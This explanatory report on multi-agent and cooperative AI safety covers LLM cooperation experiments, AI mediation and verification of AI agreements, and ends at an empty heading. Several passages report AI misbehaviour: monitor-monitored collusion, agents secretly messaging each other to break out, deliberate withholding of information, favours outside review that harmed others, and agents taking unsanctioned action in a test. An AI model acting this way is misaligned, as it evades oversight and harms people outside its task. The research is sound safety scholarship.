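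A high *δ* makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both agents expect silence forever, neither gains by being the only one to warn. Grim trigger also ends cooperation permanently after one apparent silence. If there is a 5% chance each round that a warning gets lost and looks like silence, cooperation has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 rounds.

### What can go wrong between agents

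*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together, as when two agents defending one network undo each other's changes. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers' agents keep prices high.

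Hammond and colleagues also listed seven factors that can lead to these failures. The examples here extend the story of the two companies:

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent can't tell whether its rival has seen no attacks or is hiding them |
| Network effects | One false warning passes through dozens of companies |
| Selection pressures | Companies replace agents that share warnings with agents that earn more this quarter |
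| Destabilizing dynamics | Each agent blocks some of the other's traffic, and the other responds by blocking more |
| Commitment and trust | Neither agent can prove that it will keep a promise to share |
| Emergent agency | Agents that are harmless separately can carry out an attack together |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker takes over one agent and uses its messages to mislead the others |

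Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, so they could miss all seven risk factors. Hammond and colleagues concluded that aligning each agent with its own user isn't enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests differ.

### Four abilities that help agents cooperate

Much of the field's agenda comes from Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Their version of cooperative AI includes tools that help people reach agreements with each other, as well as agents that cooperate. They named four abilities and illustrated them with self-driving cars:

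- **Understanding** means working out what others believe, want and can do. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication** means exchanging information that others can interpret and trust. A car that sees debris on the road should be able to warn the cars behind it.
- **Commitment** means making believable promises. One driver might let another cross into the lane only if the other can promise to keep moving across and not stay there.
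- **Institutions** are rules and organizations that make cooperation easier. A city might set a congestion charge, or a navigation app might spread cars over several routes.

Agents in a prisoner's dilemma need more than understanding and communication to cooperate. Each may know exactly what the other wants and promise to cooperate, but each still does better by breaking the promise. They also need a way to make the promise binding, or an institution that penalizes breaking it.

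### How to test whether agents cooperate

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a mixed-motive setting, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.
2. Train agents in that setting, or give a language model instructions for it.
3. Test the agents with unfamiliar partners, including some that don't cooperate.
4. Measure how much the group gains and how badly an uncooperative partner can exploit the agents.

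The third step matters because an agent may cooperate only with copies of itself. In the example, one agent always warns, and another starts by warning and then repeats its partner's last move. Each gets the ideal 3 points a round when it meets a copy of itself, so a test that used only copies would rate both as perfect. Against an agent that never warns, the first gets 0 in every round, while the second gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

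In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) focused on how reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, behave with unfamiliar partners. The agents could practice in a simulated world, such as an orchard where apples stop growing back if everyone picks too many. The researchers then tested them in the same world with players they had never met. In "resident" tests the agents being tested were the majority, and in "visitor" tests they were the minority and had to fit in with the other players' habits. A third kind of test filled the world with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

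Melting Pot had more than 80 test scenarios. Agents that learned to maximize the whole group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents that maximized their own. A likely reason is that agents rewarded as a group never meet a selfish partner in training, so they don't learn to protect themselves.

### Early tests of language models

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) adapted this kind of experiment for language models with a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for everyone to take 12 in the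 third month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on managing a shared fishery and two similar problems. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 8 of 15 runs. Most models never managed it. The researchers thought the weaker models failed mainly because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. The agents also lasted significantly longer when their instructions told them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

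The researchers then gave a group of four GPT-4o agents a newcomer that sought only its own profit. The number of successful runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, although in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less. The results suggest that cooperation among these agents was fragile, but the sample is small.

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference tested more varied skills, and Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. These all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the software around it. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games on a reality show. The final tests put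 them in new versions of these settings, with partners the teams hadn't seen.

The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent that the organizers called "rational". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several teams reported much higher scores during development, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. The contest is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to cooperate with strangers than about the limits of language models, especially since Gemma 2 was far from the strongest model at the time.

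### Results with newer models

Stronger models don't necessarily cooperate more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. When the models played only once, all the recent ones nearly always chose the selfish action. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) linked selfish play to training models to reason at length, but *CoopEval* also found selfish play in models without such training.

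This doesn't show that the models are selfish by nature. The researchers told each one to maximize its own points, and in a single prisoner's dilemma the selfish action does exactly that. The more useful part of the study tested whether changes to the game could make cooperation worthwhile for such agents:

- With **repetition**, the same players met again and remembered recent rounds. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.
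- With **reputation**, players met a new partner each round and saw how that partner had recently behaved. In a longer version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With **mediation**, players could let a third party choose for them under a plan that everyone could read. For example, the mediator might cooperate only if every player had handed over the decision.
- With **contracts**, players could agree to payments that depended on what each of them did.

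The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Results are scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models scored best.

| Change to the game | Average payoff | After users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
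| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Reputation, longer history | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these changes except the shorter reputation record can support full cooperation in every game the team used. The study's prisoner's dilemma has the same threshold as the earlier example, 0.5, so an 80% chance of another round was easily enough. The models nevertheless handled reputation badly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

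The last column is encouraging because competition between models favored cooperation when the game included repetition, mediation or contracts. Competition usually seems likely to reward selfishness, and it did in the unchanged game, where the more cooperative models died out. But mediation requires a mediator the players trust, and contracts require enforceable payments. Two companies in different countries may have neither, in which case repetition would be the most practical choice.

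Cooperation can also fail when helping has no downside for the helper. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one model in a simulated organization for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time and needed pieces of information that other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked for information, shared it and submitted tasks on time completed about 204 tasks.

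To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, agents mainly had to share. When software did all the sharing, they had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished work. These are the results for four of the eight models, as a percentage of the simple program's total:

| Model | Normal | Software makes requests | Software shares information |
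|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking and submitting. OpenAI's o3 was good at both but often failed to share, although it was a stronger model than o3-mini. The two failures need different remedies. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, while a small bonus for each truthful answer helped models that withheld information.

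In the normal version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. An unwillingness to share can't easily explain both figures. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many automatic requests, or it was more willing to help agents when it was also asking them for help. But Yadav and colleagues found that the agents' private notes included explicit reasoning about withholding information, so some of the failures seem to have been deliberate. Because the study tested only eight models, it can't rule out a moderate link between general ability and cooperation.

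Training can make models more or less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models that tended to cooperate became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning and could exploit even advanced models. Training with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that accounts for how the other agents learn, produced models that earned more together and still resisted greedy partners. The tests covered three two-player games, so it isn't clear whether the method would work in larger groups.

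### Could cooperating AIs restrain a dangerous one?

Woodside and Hendrycks thought cooperative AI was aimed more directly at existential risk than the other parts of systemic safety, because cooperating AI systems might themselves stop a catastrophe. If one system tried to seize power, the others could detect it, refuse to deal with it and jointly defend the resources it was trying to take.

Woodside and Hendrycks added the condition that the group must be more powerful than the system it is trying to restrain. They pointed out that the most intelligent person doesn't rule the world, so the most intelligent AI wouldn't automatically overpower all the others. They conceded that small advantages can grow into very large ones in some circumstances. Governments could make this less likely by tracking who holds large numbers of AI chips.

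A simple calculation shows how much cooperation the argument needs. If the power-seeking system has a share *s* of all the power, the others can outweigh it only if more than this fraction of their power joins the effort:

Fraction needed = *s* / (1 − *s*)

If the power-seeker has 10% of the power, cooperation among agents holding about 11% of the rest is enough to counter it. That fraction rises to 43% if the power-seeker has 30%, and to 82% if it has 45%. At 50%, even full cooperation only produces a tie. Real power doesn't simply add up, since an attacker may need only one weak point while defenders have to protect them all. But the formula shows why cooperation matters most when one system is far ahead but not yet dominant.

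Restraining a power-seeker is also a social dilemma. It takes resources and protects everyone, including those who don't help, so each AI system's owner would prefer that others do the work. The group restraining the power-seeker also has to be trustworthy. If many of its members are copies of the power-seeker, they may share its goals and take its side.

No experiment has tested the argument directly, and the closest evidence is mixed. In GovSim, the group sometimes talked a greedy newcomer into taking less, but the newcomer was no more capable than the others and didn't hide its intentions. Agents in the Concordia contest lacked several skills, including discouraging antisocial behavior, which restraint would depend on. The argument is plausible enough to justify research, but not yet strong enough to rely on as a safeguard.

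### Is cooperative skill also collusive skill?

Woodside and Hendrycks recorded the objection that cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing. The prisoner's dilemma shows how close the link is. Suppose the two companies sell the same product and "cooperate" by keeping prices high. If both keep prices high, each earns 3. If only one cuts its price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both cut prices, each earns 1. As before, grim trigger sustains cooperation whenever *δ* is at least 0.5. The only difference is that customers, who aren't players in the game, now pay for the companies' gains.

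Dafoe and colleagues also acknowledged that the abilities that help agents cooperate have harmful uses. An agent can use its understanding of others to find their weaknesses, and the ability to make believable promises also lets it make believable threats. They noted research suggesting that pricing software may learn to collude without explicit communication.

Collusion could undermine AI safety too, because many proposals for controlling AI use one system to monitor another. If the two systems collude, the monitor may stop reporting problems. The ability to cooperate, which would help AI systems restrain a dangerous one, could therefore also help them protect it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports a real case of unwanted cooperation, in which OpenAI agents left each other messages for months without detection.

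Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless proposed that large and widely shared improvements in cooperation are good on balance. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion partly cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players' gains from training do when they play each other. They also argued that larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller, parasitic ones, from the first many-celled organisms to modern states.

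This reply depends on the "widely shared" condition. If sellers get better agents and customers don't, customers can't offset the sellers' advantage. The same problem arises if AI systems become much better at coordinating with each other than people are at supervising them. The historical argument is also about which groups succeeded, and a successful group can still treat outsiders badly. The objection means that researchers should measure the effects on people outside the group, which many tests leave out, but it doesn't justify abandoning the field.

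### Does closer connection spread failures?

The second objection is that cooperation connects systems more tightly, so failures spread faster and the worst ones become larger. Suppose each agent that fails has a 10% chance of passing the fault on to each of its contacts. If each agent has four contacts, an initial failure leads to about 1.7 failures on average, counting the first. With eight contacts, the average is 5. With more than ten, each failure causes more than one new failure on average, and a single fault can spread through much of the network.

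Woodside and Hendrycks noted that this could also weaken the restraint argument, because a few extreme agents may dominate a tightly connected world. But the danger depends heavily on what passes between the agents. A fault or an intruder can spread directly from one company to another if the first company's agent can change settings on the second's servers. Much less can go wrong when agents only exchange warnings and each company checks a warning before acting on it, and these warnings also help companies stop attacks from spreading. Designers can avoid much of the danger by limiting how agents communicate and making each agent easy to disconnect.

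### Helpfulness and openness instead of bargaining skill

Woodside and Hendrycks answered the collusion objection by arguing that researchers should choose carefully which kind of cooperation to develop. They warned that some research would simply make agents better at playing games, which would increase their general abilities and might help them collude. They preferred to give agents a lasting disposition to help strangers, return favors and care whether others achieve their goals.

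They reasoned that such dispositions help cooperators more than colluders. Cooperation can include anyone who wants to join, but a price-fixing ring has to stay small. Colluders also often depend on secrecy and lies, so an honest agent that works in the open is of little use to them. Negotiating skill, by contrast, helps colluders as much as cooperators.

The proposal's weaknesses are that an agent that helps everyone is easy to exploit and that competition may eliminate it. In CoopEval, competition eliminated the more cooperative models when nothing in the game protected them. A generally helpful agent therefore needs the protection of repeated dealings, enforceable contracts or a similar arrangement, as well as some ability to refuse partners who cheat.

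Helpful agents can also harm people who aren't there to object. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents built on recent models often did each other favors outside the intended review process, and some of these favors harmed other teams. Training the agents to be honest wouldn't have been enough to prevent the harm, because they weren't plotting against anyone.

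Developers therefore have to specify whom an agent should help and who can see what it does. In the example of the two companies, each agent could send its warnings to every organization at risk, not just its partner, and keep a record that outsiders can inspect. Each agent should refuse to coordinate prices with the other, even when both owners would profit.

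## Helping people and states reach agreements with AI

People and governments can fail to cooperate for the same reasons as the AI agents in the earlier examples, even when an agreement would leave all of them better off. AI can help by drafting a text that opposing groups accept or by mediating between negotiators. If the agreement is about AI itself, the parties also need a way to check that everyone keeps it. The experimental evidence is fairly good for AI drafting and weaker for AI mediation, while the methods for checking compliance are mostly still at the design stage.

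### Drafting a statement that a divided group can accept

The best-known drafting system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Typically, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

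1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model used the opinions to write many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicted how each person would rank those statements.
4. Software combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose which statements to show the group.
5. The participants ranked these statements themselves and privately criticized the winner.
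6. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.

The team chose a voting rule for step 4 that keeps similar statements from splitting the vote. This matters because a language model often writes nearly identical candidates. If 60% of a group prefers a compromise but splits evenly between two wordings of it, a simple count of first choices gives each wording 30%, and a rival statement wins with 40%.

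To compare the system with people, the team made one participant in each of 75 groups the mediator and paid mediators a bonus for statements their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat a skilled mediator. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

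The discussions also left groups less divided. The team measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and if one person joins the majority, it scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. When people only read each other's opinions, the scores didn't change. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come more from the procedure than from the AI.

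The team got similar results with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. In that test, opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine topics, though not on Brexit. The team found no sign that slanted AI statements had caused the shifts. No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments.

### When agreement hides a minority

A statement can win broad support by leaving out what a minority cares about. The Habermas Machine did fairly well at avoiding this. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. After discussion, though, the majority side grew more often than the minority side.

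The risk is probably greater in large groups, where AI drafting would save the most work. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model was worse at representing people who said they held minority views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order of the contributions also affects such summaries. A simulated election, which these summaries didn't use, might help, but Tessler and colleagues tested groups of only about five people.

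The simulated election can also be unfair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, in which case the system would in effect miscount their votes. Participants can object to the winning statement, but they never see the statements that lost.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. Their reply answers the objection only if the statement does describe the disagreement, which organizers could ensure by publishing how many people rejected it and why.

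People who distrust AI may also be missing from discussions that it facilitates. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially those already skeptical of AI.

### A trial during a war

Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a related method between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 people took part in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group held its own online discussion, then all three held one together. Participants wrote anonymous statements and voted on each other's. Software picked out statements with support on every side, and a language model combined them into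 a short list. Reviewers from each side checked the wording before a final vote that involved no AI.

Konya and colleagues chose statements partly by the lowest level of support in any group. Suppose 95% of 90 people on one side accept a statement, but only 40% of 30 people on the other side do. The lowest level of support is 40%, even though overall support is 81%, which looks like broad agreement.

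The joint discussion produced five demands for world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region each had at least 84% support in every group. This agreement is impressive given how little trust there was at the start, but the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace. The model condensed the statements in a few hours, while people can take months to do such politically sensitive work. There was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much the AI contributed beyond speed.

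Konya and colleagues warned that the method favors bland statements, because people agree more easily on abstract ideas than on specific proposals. They suggested measuring how concrete a statement is as well as how many people support it.

The human facilitators contributed one of the most useful ideas. Israeli participants had said that justifying the October 7 attack would be unacceptable, and some facilitators worried that this would prevent discussion of its causes. They agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, meaning calling it morally right, from explaining why it happened.

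### Mediating a negotiation

A mediator has to calm people down, clear up misunderstandings, and find trades that both sides prefer to no deal. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested whether AI could do this in 164 simulated disputes. A human participant played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a customer who believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The customer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other.

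Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show their priorities, and the researchers set the customer's points in advance. The sellers' average priorities show why trades matter:

| Outcome | Customer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up, no apologies | 43 | 35 |
| Full refund, both reviews come down, both apologize | 86 | 45 |
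| No refund, both reviews come down, both apologize | 29 | 84 |

Both sides do better with a full refund, no reviews and two apologies than with a split refund, even though splitting it looks fair. The customer cares most about the money, while the seller also cares a lot about the bad review.

Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator. The AI proposed a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages, but the drop after the human mediators' messages was not significant. Another AI model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear.

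The evidence that AI mediation leads to more agreements is much weaker. One side walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Each condition had only 50 to 59 disputes, so the margin of error for the 7-point gap between AI and no mediator is about 18 points either way, and the study could easily have missed a useful effect. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, the AI seemed to help them reach more valuable deals than the human mediators did, but the effect on their combined score was just short of statistical significance.

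AI can also help each side prepare separately. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students talked to an AI or human mediator before a simulated dispute between roommates. The study mainly measured feelings such as trust and confidence, which may not lead to better deals.

A biased mediator could do harm without causing the talks to fail. In the table, both sides prefer either of the last two deals to walking away, so a mediator that favored sellers could steer both sides toward the last one and appear successful. The customer might not notice, because only the mediator sees both sides' priorities. Negotiators could test for bias by giving the mediator the same dispute many times with the parties' names and nationalities swapped. The danger is realistic, since Jensen and colleagues found that language models recommended different actions to different countries in otherwise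 identical situations.

### Checking that the parties keep an agreement

Suppose two rival states would both be safer if neither trained AI models above a certain size, but each suspects that the other would do so secretly. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 if both comply. A state that cheats gets 5 if nobody notices, but only 1 if the other side finds out in time and the agreement collapses. If *q* is the chance of detection:

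Value of cheating = 5 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 5 − 4*q*

Cheating pays whenever *q* is below 0.5, so neither state has much reason to sign unless both expect the checks to work better than that. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give a precedent from the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. They estimated how well states could check several kinds of agreement about AI:

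| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

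Most of their proposals focus on the specialized chips that AI developers use, because chips are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms. Satellites can help find a large data center but can't show what its chips are computing. To check that without exposing the data, Harack and colleagues propose roughly this procedure:

1. Both states inspect the hardware in each declared data center and then monitor it for tampering.
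2. As the chips work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the data and programs, which are short codes like the hashes in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws.
3. The inspected state later sends the encrypted data and programs to a neutral data center that both states built and guard. Computers there check that they match the earlier codes.
4. The other state's tests run inside the neutral center, and only the results come out.

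Some AI chips already have a feature for this called confidential computing, which lets a program analyze private data and reveal only the result. Another option is to put separate devices on the data center's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build these devices within months, while adding new features to AI chips would take years. But they acknowledge nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be to monitor all of a data center's traffic.

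Verification already works on a small scale between organizations that trust each other fairly well. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organization. Harack warns that confidential computing was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a country like the United States or China.

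### Cheating and exposed secrets

These checks cover only the computers a state declares. A state could train a forbidden model at a hidden site, so its rival would still need satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers, in which case inspecting only the largest would not be enough. Powerful gaming chips are another possible loophole. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checking the AI products a state offers to the public would miss secret uses, such as cyberattacks and large disinformation operations.

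The checks can also reveal too much. A human inspector may remember military secrets unrelated to the agreement. A program could do the inspection instead, and both sides can examine it beforehand to make sure it reports only the agreed result. But even a yes-or-no answer may be sensitive if it reveals whether a model can help design a weapon.

The inspecting state has secrets to protect too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a state that knows the test in advance can train its model to pass. But if the test stays secret, the inspected state can't easily tell whether the inspector is also using it to look for something else. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a private test does what its owner claims. Until such methods exist, states will probably refuse the most intrusive checks.

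This is one reason weapons are the hardest case. A military is unlikely to let a rival examine the software in its drones, even if the rival promises to look only for violations. Harack and colleagues are even more pessimistic about cyberweapons, since states can develop and store them in secret.

Governments are beginning to take an interest in verification. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office called it an important part of reducing serious AI risks and said Britain was well placed to lead. It described verification as checking claims about how developers have built, tested and assessed AI systems, and promised details of its support "in the coming months". The announcement did not mention treaties, but tools for checking a company's claims could still be a useful start, because companies can test the tools before states have to trust them with military secrets.

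### From citizens to hostile states

The experiments with citizens are weak evidence about hostile states. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments didn't have to act on their statements, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, so it could build a compromise on a false claim. A diplomat would also have a reason to mislead it, for example by calling a minor demand essential so they could trade it away later. Hale and Gratch's mediator had an advantage here, since it could see both sides' priorities and the sellers could earn a bonus based on theirs.

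Unofficial talks are a more promising use for AI. Konya and colleagues report that the United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the platform they used, some to support formal peace processes, as in Libya. In such talks, AI could translate, summarize and suggest wording without having authority over the outcome. Participants on each side would still have to persuade their governments.

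The preference for bland wording is also more dangerous in a treaty than in a statement by citizens. Two governments might accept a promise to "avoid dangerous AI development" because each reads it differently, but no inspector could check whether they kept it. Inspectors could check a limit on the computing used to train a model, although such a limit is much harder to agree on. Negotiators who use AI to draft such a treaty should therefore ask how they would verify each clause before they ask how many people support it.

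## Choosing projects to fund: the UK grants for systemic AI safety

Research on defense, forecasting and cooperation depends on funders who can choose between very different proposals. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications to its first grant program, which was for systemic AI safety, and funded 20 of them. Most of the 20 have little to do with the projects that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021.

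### What the institute asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, UK ministers offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks such as cyberattacks and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the most promising proposals would grow into longer projects and could receive more money. Applications opened on October 15. According to *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the government set aside £4 million for a first phase of about 20 grants of up to £200,000 each and promised the rest for later phases.

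AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, contrasts systemic safety with model safety, which includes testing models for harmful abilities. For cyberattacks, a model safety team would measure how much a model helps an attacker, while a systemic safety team would study how easily an attack could disable a power grid and how to protect the grid.

Whether a project was in scope depended on where the researcher would intervene. Building trust in legitimate content was therefore eligible, but training a model to be more factual was not. The government gave a similar example in May, when it invited ideas for stopping fake images on the platforms that spread them.

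This test is easy to apply to clear cases, but it can't be used to rank the proposals that pass. A project to build trust in real news might do much less good than one that makes a model more accurate. Excluding the accuracy project is still reasonable if another program can pay for it, and AISI runs a separate one for alignment research, which had £27 million in total funding when it announced its first 60 projects in February 2026.

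The AI Security Institute also wanted applicants to base their work on plausible developments over the next two to five years. It was less interested in abilities that might take much longer to arrive. The 2021 and 2022 papers looked much further ahead.

### From 300 applications to 20

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, organized the review of applications. More than 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed these 82, and AISI made the final choice. About 27% of applicants reached the panel and fewer than 7% won a grant.

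Reviewers had roughly a week to make the first cut. In its call for reviewers, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*, UKRI asked them to be free from November 28 to December 5. If three people read each application, each reviewer had about six to judge, on subjects from telecom networks to courtrooms. That is enough time to reject weak proposals, but probably not enough to rank the better ones reliably.

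AISI seems to have expected this problem, because it told applicants it might use "partial randomisation" to decide which of them reached the panel. In such a lottery, reviewers usually pick out the best and worst proposals and draw lots among the rest. This avoids ranking proposals more finely than reviewers can judge them, and it can help unfamiliar teams, which AISI wanted to reach. AISI did not mention a lottery when it announced the awards in April 2025.

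AISI also made the final decisions, and it could consider the program's objectives as well as the panel's advice. This let it choose projects that covered different sectors, even if two of the best proposals were about the same sector.

### What the 20 projects were about

Judging by the titles, the awards fit the three original strands of systemic safety like this:

| Strand | Clearly fits | Might fit |
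|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefense | None | Safety of AI agents that use operating systems; confidential ways to run AI models |
| Forecasting and decisions | None | AI guide to investment strategies; AI agents in judicial decisions; a model of hard choices for AI; AI agents for checking information |
| Cooperation | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games; cooperation among AI agents in telecom; cooperative behavior of groups of generative agents | None |

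The other 11 projects fall outside all three strands:

- disinformation during security incidents
- AI in the public sector
- workforce skills for AI-controlled machinery
- learning from AI safety incidents
- resilience and accountability in "Artificial Intelligence Navigation"
- AI safety in the workplace
- oversight of language models in clinics
- AI in high-hazard industries
- AI in wearable devices
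- synthetic data for developing self-driving cars
- AI that works out where a photo was taken

Some of the unclear cases would probably fall into a different category if more than their titles were known. The confidential computing project protects AI systems, as the 2021 paper proposed, but nothing in its title suggests that it uses machine learning to do so. The project on hard choices appears to be the one that AISI describes as improving "AI decision theory" so that AI systems choose more safely. That would improve the AI's decisions rather than a minister's, and it seems very similar to work on the model, which the scope test was supposed to exclude.

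The lack of a clear cyberdefense project is surprising, because AISI had suggested AI tools that detect and respond to attacks, and ministers kept mentioning cyberattacks when they promoted the program. Perhaps few people proposed such tools, since security companies already pay for them, or the panel preferred other proposals, but the list of winners doesn't show which.

Most of the 11 projects outside the strands treat AI as a source of danger rather than a tool for reducing it. Many of them aim to lower vulnerability, one of the terms in the risk equation. For example, one team planned to train union workers to deal with AI risks. The training would not make the AI systems less dangerous, but workers might notice a failure sooner and know whom to tell. The move from the original agenda to "resilience" means funding work like this, and it brings in sociologists, lawyers and safety inspectors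 who could not have contributed much to a machine learning project.

The grants were spread too thinly for most teams to check each other's results. Healthcare, law, transport and finance each got one or two projects. The three cooperation projects are the main exception, because their subjects are close enough for the teams to compare methods.

### Why the agenda changed

Hendrycks and colleagues had started from what machine learning researchers could do. AISI drew on sociotechnical research and safety engineering, where researchers usually start with a workplace or an industry. If a hospital wanted to use a language model, these researchers might ask who checks its advice, what the staff do when it is unavailable, and whether a nurse who notices an error can get anyone to fix it. Only some of the answers call for more machine learning. AISI cited eight works in its October 2024 call, but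 used only one, an article by Ovadya, to support using advanced AI defensively.

Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham shows the influence of safety engineering. It aimed to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them, as the aviation industry does with accidents. In 2026, AISI disclosed an incident of its own, in which AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. An investigator trained in safety engineering would examine the test environment and the staff's monitoring as well as the model's behavior.

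### What one project found

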